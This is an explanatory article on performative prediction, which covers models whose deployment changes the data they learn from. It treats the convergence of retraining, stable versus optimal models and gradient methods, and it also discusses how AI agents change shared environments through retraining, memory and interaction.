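# Performative prediction when one or many AI agents change the data they learn from

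## How a deployed model changes the data it learns from

Performative prediction is the part of machine-learning theory about models whose use changes the outcomes they predict. In the standard example, a bank trains a model on past loans to estimate how likely each applicant is to default, and it charges riskier applicants a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes their loans harder to repay, so more of them default than would have at the ordinary rate. The bank then trains its next model on records that include these loans.

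The example comes from *Performative Prediction* by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), which founded the field when a first version appeared in 2020. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the old loans all carried the same rate, and one group of applicants defaulted 10% of the time. The model learns that figure, the bank charges the group more, and 12% of them now default. The estimate was accurate for the old loans, but the bank made it too low for the new ones by using it to set the rate. Retraining moves the estimate to 12%, and the bank raises the rate again. Much of the theory is about whether this process settles on a model, which one, and whether that model is any good. These questions are harder to answer when several banks lend to the same people, and harder still when the models are AI agents that take actions themselves.

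### Feedback, drift and two kinds of prophecy

Default rates also rise in a recession, whether or not the bank uses a model. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls changes caused by a deployed model "performative drift" and changes from any other source "intrinsic drift". The same stream of data can contain both. In a hospital example from *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), an ageing population changes the mix of patients regardless of the hospital's software, while a triage model may change when patients arrive.

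Whether a model caused the change in its data matters because the usual remedy for falling accuracy is to retrain. Retraining catches up with a change that would have happened anyway, such as a recession, but when deploying the model changes the data, each retrained model changes it again.

The lender's forecasts are self-fulfilling, since labelling an applicant risky makes default more likely. Other forecasts are self-defeating. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives the example of a navigation service that reports light traffic on a road, so drivers switch to that road and it fills up. Medicine has both kinds, as Fybish and Susnjak describe. When a model forecasts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. When a model forecasts that a patient will be readmitted to hospital, the forecast triggers follow-up care that keeps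 the patient at home. Accuracy figures are misleading in both cases, because the mortality model looks accurate partly because doctors acted on its forecasts, while the readmission model looks inaccurate because the follow-up care worked.

One model can also cause several reactions at once. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) separates two in the lending case. The effect of the interest rate is easier to handle, because the bank could make each forecast conditional on the rate it intends to charge. The harder reaction to handle is applicants learning what the model rewards and rearranging their finances accordingly, which breaks the correlations in the historical data.

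### Where the idea came from

The worry predates machine learning by decades. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it forecast and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied in 1954 that a correct public forecast can still exist. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument in its simplest form. Let ŷ be a forecast between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome that follows its publication. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast at some point, and a forecast at that point comes true after publication. The proof gives no efficient way to find the point, a problem that Perdomo (2025) addresses in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*.

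The term "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used it in the 1950s for utterances that do something, such as "I do" at a wedding. The sociologist Michel Callon later applied it to economics, whose models can alter the markets they describe. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford trace this effect in the Black–Scholes model, an option-pricing formula that traders adopted from 1973 on. The title refers to cases where using a model undermines its own assumptions. Their main example is the stock-market crash of October 1987, when traders hedging with such models disturbed the share-price behaviour that the models assumed. They call such causal claims tentative, which seems right for a single crash.

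Computer scientists came to the subject by studying people who game a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that pupils do better at school if their parents own more books. If a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents would have a reason to buy books and leave them unread. In the formal model, acceptance is worth +1 to an applicant and rejection −1, and changing one's features has a cost. An applicant who would otherwise be rejected therefore changes their features whenever they can reach an accepted profile at a cost of less than 2. Perdomo and colleagues dropped the cost function and assumed only that some rule connects the deployed model to the data that follow, so strategic classification is a special case of their theory.

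### The basic definitions

A *learner* is whoever trains and deploys a model and may retrain it on the data that follow. A list of numbers θ, the model's parameters, specifies one of the available models. Each data point z records, for example, an applicant's finances and whether the applicant defaulted, and the loss function ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for the model's error on that point. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss of model θ on data from a distribution D. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner takes D as given and looks for the θ with the lowest risk.

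Performative prediction replaces the single D with a *distribution map*: a rule that gives, for every model, the distribution of data that the world produces once the learner has deployed it. In symbols this is D(θ). The rule leaves open how the effect comes about, so it covers interest rates, gaming and traffic jams alike. How strongly the data respond is the map's *sensitivity* ε, the most that the distribution can move per unit of change in the parameters:

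W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ for any two models θ and θ′

Here W is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. If ε is 0, the model doesn't change the data, and this is an ordinary prediction problem.

The basic map has no memory. Deploying the same model twice, years apart, must produce the same data both times, whatever the learner deployed in between. Borrowers with damaged credit records do not behave like that, and later extensions relax the assumption. The basic map also leaves out recessions. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put them back by mixing two sources of data in each round t:

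Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the part of the data that the model cannot affect, and αₜ is the share of the data it makes up. The data changes only through feedback from the model when αₜ = 0, and only through outside drift when αₜ = 1.

The *performative risk* of a model is its average error on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The parameters appear twice, once as the model under test and once as the cause of the test data. A model is *performatively optimal* if no available model has a lower performative risk:

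θ_PO = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on its own induced data would leave it unchanged:

θ_PS = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ_PS))

Optimality compares models by evaluating each on the data that it would itself have produced, while stability compares them all on the data that θ_PS produced. The optimal model's performative risk is therefore never higher than the stable model's, and in general neither property implies the other.

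Stability is much easier to check than optimality. A bank can deploy a model, collect data on the new loans, refit, and see whether it gets the same model. To check optimality, it would have to know how borrowers would have behaved under models it never used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber because the data it generates contain no evidence against it, even though a better model may exist.

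*Repeated risk minimization* is the idealised form of retraining. In every round the learner finds the best model for the data that the last model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

A stable model is a fixed point of this procedure. Whether the procedure reaches one depends on the sensitivity of the map and the shape of the loss.

*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) recommends adjusting a model continuously rather than searching for an equilibrium. The paper draws on fifteen years of work with government bodies. When a prosecutor's office ranks its cases by a model's score, the ranking affects which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, and the staff and the institution keep changing along with the model. This is a fair objection to treating a stable model as the final goal. It applies less to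 the narrower use of stability to describe where retraining is heading if nothing else changes.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a biased coin. Each toss has a visible feature x, either +1 or −1. The model's forecast of heads is ½ + θx, and the true probability of heads is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is the feature's own influence on the outcome, and ε, the map's sensitivity, is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. In what follows, μ and ε are both 0.2.

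Before anyone publishes a forecast, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when x = +1 and 30% when x = −1. Ordinary learning on these tosses gives θ = 0.2. Deploying that model adds εθ = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the coin's bias, so heads now come up 74% of the time when x = +1, and the forecast of 70% is too low. Refitting gives θ = 0.24. In general, the best fit to data produced under θ is μ + εθ. Repeated retraining therefore gives θ = 0.2, 0.24, 0.248, 0.2496 and so on, with each round removing four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. This limit is the stable model θ_PS, which solves θ = μ + εθ and so equals μ/(1 − ε).

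The performative risk takes one more step. If an event has probability p and the forecast is q, the squared error averages p(1 − p) + (p − q)². Putting in the coin's probability and the model's forecast gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ_PO = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when x = +1 | Actual frequency | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
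| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

Retraining achieves about three fifths of the available improvement. The optimal model achieves all of it by forecasting nearly seven points too high, because a more extreme forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict.

The coin also shows that deployment can lower a model's error even when the learner has discovered nothing new about the coin. The model with θ = 0.2 has an average error of 0.21 on its training data, but 0.194 in use. If the pull is reversed, so that ε = −0.2, the forecasts become self-defeating and the same model's error rises to 0.226 in use. Retraining then overshoots and comes back, with θ moving from 0.2 to 0.16 and then 0.168 before settling at about 0.167.

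### Three ways AI agents change a shared environment

An AI agent, in the current sense, is a system that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions. Agents can change an environment they share by retraining, which is the case the classical theory models. They can also change it by adapting through memory or context while their weights (the model's parameters) stay fixed, and by acting on each other's outputs.

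Language models already retrain on material they helped to make. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes "self-evolving" systems in which the current model influences which prompts and responses enter the next training set. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), the loop also includes people. A model's outputs affect what users read, compare and upload. Users' preferences shift, and those preferences determine which outputs the next model trains on. Agents that play against each other can also affect their own training data. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) analyses agents whose predictive model determines their *policy*, the rule for choosing an action in each situation. The policy determines what data the agents gather, and those data update the predictive model. In all these cases training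 changes θ, which changes the data, as the definitions require, although preferences that build up over time fit poorly with a map that has no memory.

An agent can also change its behaviour without any training. Its behaviour depends on both its weights and its context, the text it is given to work from, which can include records of earlier tasks. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a 9-billion-parameter language model on sequences of related tasks, 109 in all, in four environments that included a code repository and a database. With the weights fixed, replaying earlier attempts in the context raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%, so most of the improvement on these tasks came from changes in context, which a theory of retraining does not cover.

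Memory can also carry changes from one agent to another. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave each of two models access to the lessons the other had stored from simulated banking conversations. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22 percentage points with the lessons from Claude Sonnet 5, and Sonnet's rose by about 7 points with Mistral's. All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. Both this experiment and the tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues measured changes in the agents, but neither measured how the agents change their environment. In the tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, every attempt began in a fresh session, so nothing an agent did altered the environment for later tasks. An agent that edits one company's code every day, by contrast, keeps working on code it has already changed. Its θ stays constant, so the data distribution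 D(θ) should too, but its behavior and the code both change. One could count the stored text as part of θ, but adding notes after each task differs from finding the best model for the latest data.

Agents can alter each other's surroundings even if none of them learns or remembers anything. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle for 100 steps. At each step, every agent received a description of where the others stood relative to it and chose to advance, stay or move back. Each call to the model was independent of the last, and no instruction mentioned synchronizing. When the description consisted of a few summary numbers, agents running GPT-5.4-mini ended up closely aligned in all six runs at each of two step sizes. None of the runs ended in close alignment when the description was a histogram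 of the same positions. Agents running Claude showed the reverse at the larger step size. The weights did not change during a run, so θ was constant whether or not the agents aligned.

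## When retraining a single model settles down

In the coin example, each round of retraining removed four fifths of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles in the same way on a wide class of problems if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss has a suitable shape. Their condition combines the sensitivity ε of the distribution map, the smoothness β of the loss, and its strong convexity γ.

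### Sensitivity, smoothness and strong convexity

The earth mover's distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose a new lending model pushes 2% of borrowers from repayment into default, and the two outcomes are one unit apart. The new data are then 0.02 away from the old. The distance is also 0.02 if nobody's outcome changes but every borrower's debt goes up by 0.02 units.

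Sensitivity measures this distance relative to the change in the model that caused it. Raising the coin's θ by 0.1 shifts 0.1 × ε of the probability from one side of the coin to the other, so the ε in the coin's formula equals the sensitivity of its map. A map with finite sensitivity has no jumps. If a map does jump, so that the data flip from one extreme to the other when θ crosses a threshold, two almost identical models produce completely different data, and there may be no stable model.

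The other two numbers describe the loss. Picture the average loss on the current data as a landscape over all the available models, with retraining as a search for its lowest point. When the data change, the slopes of the landscape change too. Smoothness limits by how much: if a data point moves by one unit, the slope at any given model changes by at most β. In symbols, with ∇ℓ for the gradient (the slope of the loss as the parameters vary),

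‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖

Strong convexity means the loss is shaped like a bowl whose sides steepen at a rate of at least γ, so the slope at distance r from the bottom is at least γr. A small tilt moves the bottom of a deep, narrow bowl much less than the bottom of a shallow one. A tilt that adds a slope of s moves the bottom by at most s/γ.

If two deployed models are one unit apart, the data they produce differ by at most ε. The slopes of the two loss landscapes then differ by at most εβ, so their lowest points are at most εβ/γ apart.

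### The contraction theorem and its proof

That last quantity is the contraction factor, ρ = εβ/γ. If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point:

‖θₜ − θ_PS‖ ≤ ρᵗ‖θ₀ − θ_PS‖

For the coin, β and γ are both 2, so ρ equals ε, which was 0.2. Each round therefore leaves one fifth of the previous distance. Seven rounds remove 99% of the initial distance when ρ = 0.5, but the same reduction can take 44 rounds when ρ = 0.9.

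Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* that a learner cannot lower ρ by changing the units of the parameters. Doubling the scale halves ε, but it also halves β and divides γ by four, so ρ stays the same.

Let G(θ) be the model that retraining produces from the data D(θ). For any two deployed models θ and θ′, let r be the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′). The proof compares two slopes at G(θ′), both measured in the direction away from G(θ).

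1. On the data D(θ), the bottom of the bowl is at G(θ), a distance r away. Strong convexity therefore makes the slope at G(θ′) at least γr.
2. On the data D(θ′), the bottom of the bowl is at G(θ′) itself, so the slope there is zero. (If G(θ′) lies on the edge of the allowed set of models, the slope may be negative, which only helps the argument.)
3. The two slopes differ only because the data differ. Turning D(θ′) into D(θ) takes at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ of work, and each unit of work changes the slope by at most β. The slopes therefore differ by at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
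4. Together these give γr ≤ εβ‖θ − θ′‖. Dividing by γ gives r ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

When ρ is below 1, retraining brings any two models closer, because curvature pulls them together more strongly than the shift in the data pushes them apart.

When ρ < 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. Each retraining step is at most ρ times as long as the one before, so the step lengths have a finite sum and the models converge to a limit. There cannot be two different stable models, because retraining would have to leave both unchanged and also bring them closer together.

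### What goes wrong without each condition

Perdomo and colleagues also constructed an example for each condition in which retraining fails without it. Their example without strong convexity uses the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y that always equals εθ. Deploying any positive θ makes y positive, and the best model for that data is −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the best model is then 1. Retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, although 0 is a stable model. This happens however small ε is, because the loss is linear in θ, so any nonzero y puts its minimum at 1 or −1.

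Adding a penalty of γθ²/2 turns the loss from a flat sheet into a bowl. Retraining then replaces θ with −ρθ, which still changes sign every round but shrinks towards 0 if ρ is below 1. Practitioners often add such penalties, called regularisation, for other reasons. A learner can therefore make retraining converge by adding a large enough penalty, but the model will usually fit the data less closely.

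The example without smoothness is a bowl with a crease in it:

ℓ = C max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)²

Again y equals εθ, and C is a large constant. The slope changes abruptly at the crease, so a tiny shift in the data can change the slope a lot. Starting from θ = 2, retraining moves the model to −1/(2ε), then back to 2, and the cycle repeats. A weaker response from the data (a smaller ε) makes the jumps longer. With ε = 0.05, the model alternates between 2 and −10.

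The last example has a well-behaved loss, the squared error (y − θ)², and an outcome of y = 1 + εθ. The best fit to the data is 1 + εθ, so ρ equals ε. With ε = 1, each round of retraining adds 1 to θ, so no stable model exists. With ε = 2, a stable model exists at θ = −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving further from −1 each round.

These examples rule out any general guarantee with a weaker limit on ρ. Retraining can still converge when ρ is 1 or more, because ρ bounds the worst case over all pairs of models. In Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation, retraining converged at small values of ε, although only 0.01 met the condition.

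A stable model can exist even when the theorem does not apply. One always exists if the sensitivity is finite, the loss is convex and continuous, and the set of models is closed and bounded. The linear example meets these requirements, but retraining never reaches its stable model unless it starts there.

### Single gradient steps and finite samples

Repeated risk minimization assumes that the learner solves every training problem exactly and sees the whole distribution. In repeated gradient descent, the learner instead takes one step downhill on the current data and deploys the result:

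θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × (the average gradient of the loss at θₜ on D(θₜ))

Here η is the step size. Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only for ε below γ/(β + γ), even with very small steps, and left open whether single steps converge in fewer cases than full retraining. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that they don't, because single steps with a suitable step size converge whenever ρ is below 1. When ρ is 1 or above, there are problems where no choice of step sizes works. Their convergence proof required the stable model to lie away from the edge of the allowed set, but Lee and Zrnic later removed this restriction.

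Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use an argument by Drusvyatskiy and Xiao to explain why the steps go the right way. Ideally, the learner would follow the gradient on the stable model's data, but it can only measure the gradient on the data it has. At distance r from the stable model, the ideal gradient is at least γr long, and the measured one differs from it by at most εβr. The error is thus at most a fraction ρ of the ideal gradient. For any ρ below 1, the measured direction is off by less than 90 degrees, and for ρ = 0.5 it is off by at most 30. The error also shrinks as the model approaches the stable one.

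Single steps are slower, though. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the step size in the proof guarantees a 5% reduction in distance per deployment, compared with 50% for full retraining.

The guarantee is weaker when models are trained on finite samples. For full retraining, Perdomo and colleagues needed ρ below ½ and showed only that the models reach a small neighbourhood of the stable model and, with high probability, stay there. The proof requires each sample to be close to the true distribution in earth mover's distance, and the number of data points needed for this grows exponentially with the number of values recorded in each one. With ten features and one outcome, halving the size of the neighbourhood multiplies the required sample by 2¹¹, or 2,048.

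Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this explosion by analysing learners that take a gradient step after each data point. Their guarantee holds for any ρ below 1, given a bound on how noisy the gradients are. In "greedy" deployment, the learner releases the updated model after every data point, while in "lazy" deployment it takes more and more steps offline between releases. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 100 data points and 100 deployments to reach an expected squared distance of 0.01 from the stable model. A lazy schedule whose samples per round grow with the square of the round number needs about 1,000 data points but only 10 deployments. In experiments on estimating an average that shifted with the published estimate, greedy deployment did better when the feedback was weak and lazy deployment did better when it was strong.

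### Old data and neural networks

The theorem assumes that each new model learns only from the latest data. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that learners that combine data from several past deployments converge on a broader class of problems than learners that use only the latest data.

For example, suppose the loss is again the squared error and the outcome is y = 1 − 1.2θ, a self-defeating forecast with a sensitivity of 1.2. Retraining on only the latest data gives 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 and ever wider swings. Weighting the last two data sets equally gives 0, 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.66, 0.51, 0.30 and so on, converging to the stable value of about 0.45. Averaging helps because successive data sets err in opposite directions. It would not stabilize the runaway example with ε = 2, where they err in the same direction.

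Strong convexity is a more serious restriction, because a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by describing models through their predictions. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produced it. People also tend to react to a model's predictions rather than its parameters, so it is natural to measure sensitivity in terms of predictions too. The new contraction factor is √(Cε)·M/γ, where ε and γ now refer to predictions, M is the steepest slope of the loss, and C limits how far a deployment can thin out any part of the original data.

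However, the proof measures changes in the data by the χ² divergence, which is infinite if one model produces cases that are impossible under another. Its assumption would therefore fail if applicants responded by moving to values that no one had before. Full convergence also requires that the average of any two available prediction functions be available. Neural networks of fixed size generally don't meet this condition, and retraining is then guaranteed only to reach a small neighbourhood of the stable model.

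### Environments that remember past models

In all of these results, the data depend only on the model now in use. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let them depend on their own past as well. If dₜ is the distribution in round t, a fixed transition rule Tr produces it from the previous distribution and the current model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

In one version, a share δ of the population responds to the new model in each round and the rest stays as it was, so dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ). Retraining then settles only when it reaches a stable pair, in which the model is the best one for the distribution and continuing to use it leaves the distribution unchanged.

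Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable pair if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

where ε now limits how strongly the new distribution can depend on the model and on the old distribution. This is stricter than ρ < 1. When β = γ, for example, ε must be below ½ instead of 1. An example shows that the stricter limit is necessary. Let the outcome in each round be 1 + ε × (last outcome) + ε × (current model), with squared error as the loss. Retraining sets the model equal to the last outcome, so the past acts twice, once directly and once through the model. The gap between successive models is multiplied by 2ε each round. With ε = 0.6 it grows by a fifth every time, whereas without the memory term it would shrink by two fifths.

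One can instead leave each model in place until the data stop moving, and only then retrain. Brown and colleagues prove that this converges too, but more slowly. It doesn't help in the example either. With ε = 0.6, the outcome settles at (1 + 0.6θ)/0.4, so each retraining multiplies the gap by 1.5.

Retraining still converges under the original condition ρ < 1 when the population consists of several groups that react with different delays, the first to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. However, the groups can fare differently before retraining converges. In a lending simulation with three groups, the quickest group received about 2% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds.

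*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on the whole history of models. It defines a sequence of deployed models as stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced.

### Environments that also drift for outside reasons

When a recession arrives, the stable model itself moves, so retraining cannot converge to a fixed point. In the mixture that Lee and Zrnic study, a share αₜ of the data comes from sources the model cannot affect. They prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance to that round's stable model by a factor of at most

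(1 − αₜ)εβ/γ

Outside data weaken the feedback. If εβ/γ is 1.5, the original theorem does not guarantee convergence, but when 40% of the data come from outside, the factor falls to 0.9.

What remains guaranteed is that retraining keeps up with a slowly moving target. Lee and Zrnic measure this by regret, which adds up, over all rounds, how much the performative risk of the deployed model exceeds that of the round's stable model. With ρ now standing for the contraction factor at the smallest outside share in any round,

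regret ≤ L/(1 − ρ) × (initial distance to the stable model + total distance the stable model travels)

where L limits how fast performative risk can change with θ. If the outside conditions and their share stay constant, the target does not move and total regret stays bounded however long the process runs. If they change sharply every round, the bound grows with every round and promises little.

An experiment with simulated credit applicants, whose features followed a distribution fitted to 1,500 real records, supported this. When the outside data changed at random, regret was lower the faster their share of the data set declined. When the outside data never changed, regret was lower the more slowly their share declined, and lowest when they made up the whole data set. A stable outside source helps the learner settle, while an erratic one keeps changing what the learner has to fit.

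### Labels only for accepted cases

A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this alone can keep retraining from finding the best model. In the paper's example, every applicant would repay, and each has a feature x, which is −1 for 90% of people and +1 for the rest. As the model's single parameter θ increases from 0 to a limit B, it predicts a higher chance of repayment for x = +1 and a lower one for x = −1. The best choice on the full data is θ = 0. But with any positive θ, the bank accepts only people with x = +1. They all repay, so θ = B fits their records best, and retraining on those records moves θ to B and keeps it there.

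In this example, the model affects only which labels the bank sees, so ε is 0 and the original theorem would predict convergence in a single round. The model is crude, and with a second parameter for the overall repayment rate it could fit all applicants. Richer models can still go wrong in the same way when data on accepted applicants poorly predicts whether rejected ones would repay.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining. For each rejected applicant, the learner uses a range that must contain the probability of repayment and trains on a pessimistic loss based on that range. Let κ be the largest gap that one round can create between this procedure and retraining with all labels. If ρ is below 1, the models it produces end up within κ/(1 − ρ) of the true stable model. They may keep moving inside that region, because the pessimistic loss need not be smooth and the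 proof of convergence no longer applies. The gap κ shrinks as the bank rejects fewer people and the ranges narrow.

Records of similar applicants whom the bank accepted earlier can narrow the ranges, but only if the bank knows how quickly repayment varies between similar people. The bank cannot learn this from accepted cases alone when a fixed cut-off decides who gets a loan, so it would have to know it from another source or accept a few applicants at random. Training on more of the old accepted cases doesn't help. In a simulated lending market, a method that reused data from past deployments did almost exactly as badly as one that used only the latest accepted cases.

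### What a practitioner would have to know

The learner chooses the loss, so it can usually calculate γ and raise it by adding a penalty. The smoothness β is harder to bound, because for many losses it depends on how large the features can get, and people may change their features in response to the model. For simplicity, Perdomo and colleagues calculated β in their credit-scoring simulation only for the models that retraining produced, rather than bounding it for every available model.

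The sensitivity ε is the hardest to establish, because it covers every pair of available models, including those never deployed. Comparing the data from two deployments gives only a lower bound on ε, and only if outside drift hasn't contributed to the difference. The comparison can therefore show that ρ is too large, but not that it is small enough. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed response rule exists, let alone measure how sensitive it is. They recommend reading the guarantees as conditional statements that retraining is sensible if the world does not react too strongly.

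Hard cut-offs can also cause trouble, because if people respond to being accepted or rejected rather than to a score, a tiny change in the model can flip the decision for many of them at once. As Valdrighi and colleagues note, the map may then have no finite sensitivity. A practitioner would also need to know how long the population takes to respond to a new model and which outcomes are never recorded.

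One way to check the theorem's conditions doesn't require knowing these constants. Under those conditions, each full retraining changes the model by at most ρ times as much as the previous one did. If the changes grow by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one condition has failed. Shrinking changes are much weaker evidence that the conditions hold. For example, when the bank learns only from accepted applicants, its model stops changing at θ = B, as far as possible from the stable model it would have found with complete records.

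## When the lowest error comes from steering outcomes

When retraining converges, the resulting model usually doesn't have the lowest possible error. The coin's retraining, for example, stopped at θ = 0.25, while the optimum was 0.333. To reach the optimum, a learner has to account for how its model changes the data. Such a learner can also lower its error by making outcomes easier to predict, whether or not that is good for anyone else.

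### The part of the gradient that retraining leaves out

Adjusting a model changes its performative risk in two ways: the model makes different errors on the data it already has, and its deployment produces different data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write the gradient of the performative risk as the sum of these effects:

∇PR(θ) = average of ∇ℓ(z; θ) + average of ℓ(z; θ)∇log p_θ(z)

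Both averages are over D(θ), and p_θ(z) is how likely the data point z is once θ is in use. The left-hand average, the fixed-data term, leaves out the effect of θ on the data. The right-hand average, the response term, measures whether a change in θ makes high-loss data points more common or rarer. Retraining stops where the fixed-data term is zero. The two terms cancel at the optimum, unless the optimum lies on the edge of the allowed set.

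The response term can reverse the direction the learner should move. In the earlier runaway example, the loss was (y − θ)² and the outcome was y = 1 + 2θ. At θ = 0 the outcome is 1, so the fixed-data term is −2 and retraining raises θ. But the outcome rises twice as fast as θ, which adds a response term of +4. The full slope is therefore +2, so lowering θ reduces the error. Following the full gradient leads to the stable model at θ = −1, which retraining moves away from. The error there is zero, so the stable model is also optimal.

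### How far apart the stable and optimal models can be

Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most

2Lε/γ

where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The reasoning is short. Let r be the distance between the two models. On the stable model's data, the stable model sits at the bottom of the bowl, so the optimal model's loss there is at least γr²/2 higher. Deploying the optimal model moves the data by at most εr, which can reduce its loss by at most Lεr. The optimal model's performative risk can't exceed the stable model's, so the reduction must make up for the deficit. Hence γr²/2 ≤ Lεr, which gives the bound.

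When L is large, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. Miller and colleagues show this with the loss −βθz + γθ²/2 and data that always equal εθ. With β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75 and models between −10 and 10, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so the model converges to 0. The performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)θ², or −0.25θ², so retraining converges to the model with the highest risk, while the models at −10 and 10 have the lowest. L is 10 here, so the bound allows a distance of 15, although the two ends are only 10 away from 0.

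The loss in this example is smooth and strongly convex, and the contraction factor is below 1, but the performative risk is concave, shaped like an upside-down bowl. Perdomo and colleagues had already pointed out that this could happen. An optimum can also exist when there is no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives an example with a discontinuous map and an optimum at ½.

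### Finding the optimum

If the performative risk is convex, a learner can search for its lowest point without getting stuck in a local dip. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex if ρ = εβ/γ is at most ½ and the map satisfies a condition they call mixture dominance. Under this condition, when one model is a weighted average of two others, any fixed model does at least as well on the data the averaged model produces as on a mixture, with the same weights, of the data the other two produce. A yes-or-no outcome whose probability is linear in θ meets this condition for any loss. The limit of ½ cannot be raised in general, because the example above meets the condition and turns concave as soon as ρ exceeds ½. When ρ is between ½ and 1, retraining is sure to converge but may converge to the worst model.

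For some distribution maps, the squared error is convex no matter how strong the feedback is. Suppose a forecaster predicts the winning margin in an election, and a forecast of a large margin keeps some voters at home. If the actual margin shifts in proportion to the model's parameters θ, the forecast error is linear in θ however strongly voters react, so its square is convex.

Convexity alone doesn't give the learner the gradient, since the response term depends on an unknown map. One option is to deploy slightly altered models and compare their errors. Such derivative-free methods need on the order of d²/Δ² data points to get within Δ of the lowest risk, where d is the number of parameters. Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method for the case where data consist of a baseline plus a shift proportional to θ:

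1. The learner deploys n randomly chosen models and regresses the resulting data on their parameters, which gives an estimate μ̂ of the shift per unit of θ. It then deploys the model θ = 0 to collect n baseline data points.
2. The learner adds μ̂θ to each baseline point to simulate the data under any θ, and picks the θ with the lowest simulated risk.

This takes on the order of d/Δ data points if each point records about as many values as the model has parameters. Ignoring constants, a model with ten parameters and Δ = 0.01 needs 1,000 data points instead of a million.

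In a credit-scoring simulation with weak feedback, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples and was clearly more accurate than retraining. The derivative-free method was still improving after a million samples. With feedback a million times stronger, far outside the range the theory covers, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and the derivative-free method never became useful. The test favoured the two-stage method because the simulated applicants shifted their features in proportion to θ, exactly as that method assumes. A real bank would also have to lend according to randomly chosen models during the first stage.

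Other methods estimate the response term directly. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) describes performative gradient descent, which requires either the probability density of the data under each model or a formula that turns baseline data into the data under θ. Fybish and Susnjak also list a distributionally robust method for learners whose assumed map from models to data is somewhat wrong. All of these methods are designed to minimize performative risk, on the assumption that doing so is desirable.

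### Lower error through exaggeration

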